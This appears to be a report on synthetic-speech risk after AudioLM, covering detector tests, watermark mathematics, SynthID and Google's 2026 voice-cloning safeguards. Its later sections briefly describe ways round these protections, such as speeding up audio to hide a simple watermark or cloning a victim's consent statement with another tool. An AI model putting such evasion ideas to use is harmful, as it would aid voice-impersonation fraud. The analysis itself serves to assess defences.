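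Gozalo-Brizuela and Garrido-Merchán (2023) left both the warning and the detector out of their entry on AudioLM in *ChatGPT is not all you need*, a review of large generative models. They repeated the 51.2% result from the listening test and concluded that people cannot tell AudioLM's speech from real speech. They also listed AudioLM among models that take text as input, which it does not, and wrote that its programming interface was on GitHub, a site for sharing code, although Google had not released one. They may have confused the model with its demonstration page or with the outside programmer's code.

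Barnett studied how often audio researchers discussed harm. She searched for papers from February 2018 to the start of February 2023, and 171 of the 884 results met her criteria. Of these, 112 mentioned a possible benefit to society but only 16, or 9%, discussed a possible harm. Among 32 text-to-speech papers, two did. Barnett classified all the papers herself, so borderline cases depend on one person's judgement, but a few such cases could not explain the gap between 112 and 16.

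AudioLM falls within the period she searched but is not on her list. She may have missed it because she searched for phrases such as "generative model", while AudioLM describes its approach as language modelling. Including it would have raised the count to 17 of 172, still just under 10%.

The AudioLM researchers had done more to address harm than most in their field. Nearly all the papers that discussed harm had only one to three sentences on it, and only six had a short section on ethics or wider effects. The AudioLM paper had such a section and a working detector, but it had only one sentence on deliberate misuse, about as little as the other papers had on harm.

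## Independent detection tests, watermarks and Google's voice-cloning product, 2023 to 2026

The AudioLM researchers relied on software to detect synthetic speech that people can't tell from real speech. Outsiders could not run Google's detector, so the independent evidence comes from tests of other detectors.

In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested several detectors on 12 types of fake audio from recent audio language models, including AudioLM. The best detector had an equal error rate of 0% on most types, which was better than the researchers had expected. Its training data included real recordings that had been passed through neural codecs and labelled as fake. Many audio language models use such a codec to produce sound, so the detector could recognise fake audio from generators that were not in its training data.

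This is encouraging for the hope expressed in the 2022 paper, but the test was easy. Demonstration clips are few, clean and chosen by developers. Even a perfect score on the 48 AudioLM clips would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6%. A detector trained this way is also prone to flagging genuine speech because a codec has processed it, a fault that Cuccovillo and colleagues described.

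Detectors did much worse on fakes that had circulated in public. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues collected material from social media and from users of a detection service, including 56.5 hours of audio. They measured the area under the curve, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real clip, which is 50% for guessing. For openly available audio detectors, the figure was 48% lower than on earlier benchmarks, so a detector that had been near 100% would fall close to guessing. Commercial detectors and open ones retrained on some of the new material did better, but they did not match human forensic analysts.

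Human listeners cannot make up for weak detection software. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (first released in 2024), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played people AI clones of real voices. When participants heard a clone and a recording of the real person, they judged the two to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they recognised the synthetic ones about 60% of the time. The first result is more relevant to impersonation than AudioLM's listening test, but neither shows how well a clone would fool a relative.

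### Accidental traces and deliberate marks

A classifier like AudioLM's detector searches for flaws that a generator leaves by accident. It works without the cooperation of the generator's developer, but each new model may leave different flaws, or fewer. The accuracy of Google's own classifier fell to 82.5% on SPEAR-TTS for a reason of this kind. A watermark is a signal that the developer adds on purpose, and its detector looks only for that signal.

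A textbook watermark shows why this is an easier problem. Suppose the waveform is a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The developer picks a secret random sequence $w$ of +1s and −1s, and releases $y_i = x_i + \varepsilon w_i$, where $\varepsilon$ is too small to hear. The detector multiplies the clip by the secret sequence and takes the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i w_i = \varepsilon + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i w_i$$

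The speech is unrelated to the secret sequence, so the last term is close to zero. Its typical size is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the numbers in the waveform. An unmarked clip gives only this noise, while a marked clip also gives $\varepsilon$, which stands out more from the noise as the clip gets longer.

The table assumes a watermark one hundredth as strong as the speech, and audio with 24,000 samples per second, the default rate of Google's current speech models. The detector raises an alarm when the average exceeds four times the typical noise.

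| Clip length | Mark, as a multiple of the noise | Marked clips caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.5 | Under 1% |
| 10 seconds | 4.9 | 82% |
| 30 seconds | 8.5 | Over 99.9% |

At this setting, about 1 unmarked clip in 30,000 would cause a false alarm. In 100,000 real recordings, that is about 3 false alarms, compared with 1,400 from a classifier with a 1.4% false-alarm rate. The rate comes from the randomness of the secret sequence, so an unfamiliar accent or microphone does not raise it.

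The textbook version is fragile, however, because speeding the clip up slightly would put the sequence out of step with the audio and hide the mark. Practical watermarks are more complex, and this formula doesn't give their error rates.

A watermark also shows nothing about audio from a generator that does not add it. Let $\pi$ be the share of clips that are synthetic, and $c$ the share of those in which the detector finds a mark. If false alarms are negligible, the chance that a clip without a detectable mark is synthetic is

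$$\frac{\pi(1-c)}{\pi(1-c) + (1-\pi)}.$$

If 10% of the recordings people check are synthetic and half of those fakes carry a readable mark, finding no mark lowers the chance that a recording is fake from 10% to 5.3%. If only a tenth of the fakes carry one, the chance falls to 9.1%, which hardly justifies checking. Fraudsters can choose a generator that adds no mark, so the share of fakes with a readable mark, $c$, is probably lowest among those that do the most harm.

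Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence, but only that AI was involved. It doesn't show whether the person whose voice was used agreed to it, and plenty of watermarked speech will be legitimate, such as an audiobook in a licensed voice.

### SynthID and its public detector

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced its SynthID watermark for images in August 2023. It extended SynthID to audio that November, starting with music from its Lyria model. The software converts the waveform into a spectrogram, adds the watermark to it and converts the result back into sound. Google DeepMind designed the watermark to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes in speed.

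Google later extended its SynthID watermark to speech, stating in *Gemini 2.5’s native audio capabilities* (2025) that all audio from the Gemini 2.5 models carried it. This was less than three years after the AudioLM researchers had suggested exploring watermarks.

ElevenLabs, which already had a classifier for its own clips, adopted Google's SynthID watermark in June 2026 (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*). If only Google had used the watermark, checking for it would not have detected clones made with ElevenLabs' tools.

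For more than a year, Google let only selected testers use the SynthID Detector, its website for checking files. Everyone else had to use Google's Gemini assistant or OpenAI's site, as Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. Google opened the detector to the public on 7 October 2026. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presented it as a way to identify content from Google's AI and its partners' tools.

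The detector accepts images, video and audio. Simons lists Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao as developers whose watermarks it can read, with Apple to follow. The list omits ElevenLabs, although the company had adopted SynthID more than three months earlier. The detector may therefore find no watermark in a cloned voice that carries one.

Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, notes that a clean scan can't prove a person made the file. Google deletes an upload after returning the result, but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours. It also bars bulk queries, which makes it harder for a forger to submit hundreds of altered copies until one passes, but also means that a bank could not screen its calls through the site.

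### Google's return to voice cloning

Google had gone back to cloning voices for a limited group of customers before the 2026 launch. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* documents Instant Custom Voice, a service that needed two recordings of up to ten seconds each. One was a sample of the voice. In the other, the speaker read a sentence saying that they owned the voice and consented to Google using it for a synthetic voice model. Google Cloud supplied the sentence in about 30 languages and regional variants, and customers could not substitute their own.

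In return, the customer received a "voice cloning key", a string of text that encoded the voice. The customer stored the key and sent it with the words to be spoken. Google Cloud set no limit on how many keys a customer could hold, and several devices could use the same key at once. The service could also use a key made from American English to speak German, French, Spanish or Portuguese in that voice.

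Google restricted its voice-cloning product mainly by limiting who could use it. Google Cloud's *voice cloning*, a setup guide from 2025, describes the feature as "currently restricted access" and directs customers to request it. The service was still in private preview late that year, although Google extended key creation to its EU and US regions in October, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud TTS release notes*. Three years after withholding AudioLM, Google was thus offering voice cloning to customers it approved.

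Google's more widely available speech models still came with preset voices. Google's *Improving Gemini Text-to-Speech models for better control and capabilities* announced that developers could use Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS and 2.5 Pro TTS through its API. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS followed on 15 April 2026. Users could direct its tone and pace with typed commands and choose among regional accents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS model offers unparalleled control over AI voices* (2026). According to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, the model supported more than 70 languages and its audio carried a SynthID watermark.

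The Decoder's *Google appears to be preparing voice cloning for Gemini 3 Flash* described a hidden "Create Your Voice" option in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models. The option opened a window for recording or uploading audio but did not yet work.

Google launched its voice-cloning feature on 23 September 2026 with Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and the cheaper Flash-Lite TTS, which Rechis and Cowen (2026) introduced in *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*. Flash TTS can recreate a voice from a 30-second sample, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*. Google's developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, lists this "voice replication" for both models. Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* lists both as generally available, a later release stage than the Cloud service's private preview.

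The sample is ten times as long as AudioLM's three-second prompt, but the user has far more control over the result. AudioLM generated its own words, whereas the new models read whatever the user types, and Google shows developers how to have a line "whispered urgently" or to insert a gasp or a sob. Those options are useful for audiobooks, but they would also help a fraudster call a parent in the voice of a frightened child, so the safeguards have more misuse to prevent than they would have had in 2022.

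### How the 2026 safeguards work

As a first safeguard, the user must supply, along with the voice sample, a recording in which the voice's owner gives consent aloud. According to Constantin, Google's system creates the voice only if it finds that the same person is speaking in both recordings.

Google can then store the voice for later use. A developer's project can hold up to 200 custom voices, and Google deletes any that go unused for a year. A developer who doesn't want Google to store the voice can instead get a key that expires after seven days.

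Google also embeds its SynthID watermark in every clip from its Gemini audio models. It adds a record of where the file came from, using C2PA, an industry standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Deutscher (2026), in *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models*, explains that the record shows when a file was generated and whether anyone has modified it since. Deutscher writes that every audio file gets a record, while Constantin mentions records only for replicated voices, so cloned speech should have one in either case.

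Google blocks voice replication in AI Studio in several regions, including the UK, the European Economic Area, India, Texas and Illinois, according to *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* (Keverenge, 2026). Developers can also replicate voices through Google's programming interface, and Google's general guide to the speech models doesn't mention regional limits for the interface.

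Google probably chose these regions because of privacy law. Illinois and Texas both regulate how companies collect voiceprints, and European law gives special protection to biometric data that identifies a person. If Google applies the block based on the user's location, it does little to protect potential victims, because someone elsewhere could still submit a recording of a person in Texas. Only the consent check would then guard against misuse.

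### How far they answer the 2022 warning

The AudioLM paper warned that people could be impersonated, and the consent check addresses this risk. A fraudster who takes 30 seconds of a stranger's voice from an online video can't clone it with Google's service without a second recording in which that person agrees. People rarely say they agree to this by chance, especially if the service requires fixed wording, as the earlier Cloud service did.

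However, the check is a voice-identification system, and the paper also warned that synthetic speech could fool such systems. A fraudster could use another company's cloning tool to produce the consent statement in the victim's voice. If Google only compares the two voices, a good enough clone would pass. Google could run a synthetic-speech detector on the consent recording, but its developer guide does not describe such a step. Keverenge and Deutscher both reported the consent requirement without testing it.

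This attack may be of little use to most fraudsters, because anyone who can already clone a voice well enough to pass the check has little need of Google's version unless it is cheaper or more expressive. The larger weakness is that the check applies only to Google's service. It makes that service less convenient for impersonation but doesn't affect other voice-cloning tools.

SynthID and C2PA can't stop a fraudulent call while it is happening. The victim can't hear any mark in the voice, and would have to record the call and upload it to check. Both are more useful afterwards, for example to a journalist with a leaked recording or an investigator who wants to know which company's tool produced it.

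C2PA is particularly weak on the telephone because its record is attached to a file, and a call transmits only sound. Some of the formats that developers can choose also have no obvious place for the record. By default, Google streams speech as raw audio without the header of a normal sound file. It also offers two telephone formats, at rates as low as 8,000 samples per second. SynthID is better suited to calls because its mark is in the sound, but the mark would have to survive the phone line's loss of high frequencies.

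The watermark would protect a bank that identifies customers by voice only if the bank's own software checked each caller for SynthID, and the public website is not built for that. The bank would still need a classifier to detect clones from generators that don't add a watermark, and classifiers produce false alarms.

Google has published less about how well the new models imitate a person than it did for AudioLM. The AudioLM paper included a test of how closely a replicated voice matches its owner's, the measure that matters most for impersonation. The benchmarks on Google DeepMind's product page cover only expressiveness, voice design and listeners' preferences.

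The same gap exists for uncommon accents, a concern raised in the 2022 paper. Google DeepMind reports an accent score of 60.8 for Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS on a benchmark by Hume AI, compared with 45.4 for ElevenLabs. That benchmark tests voices designed from a written description, so it doesn't show whether a speaker with an uncommon accent would get a faithful copy of their own voice.
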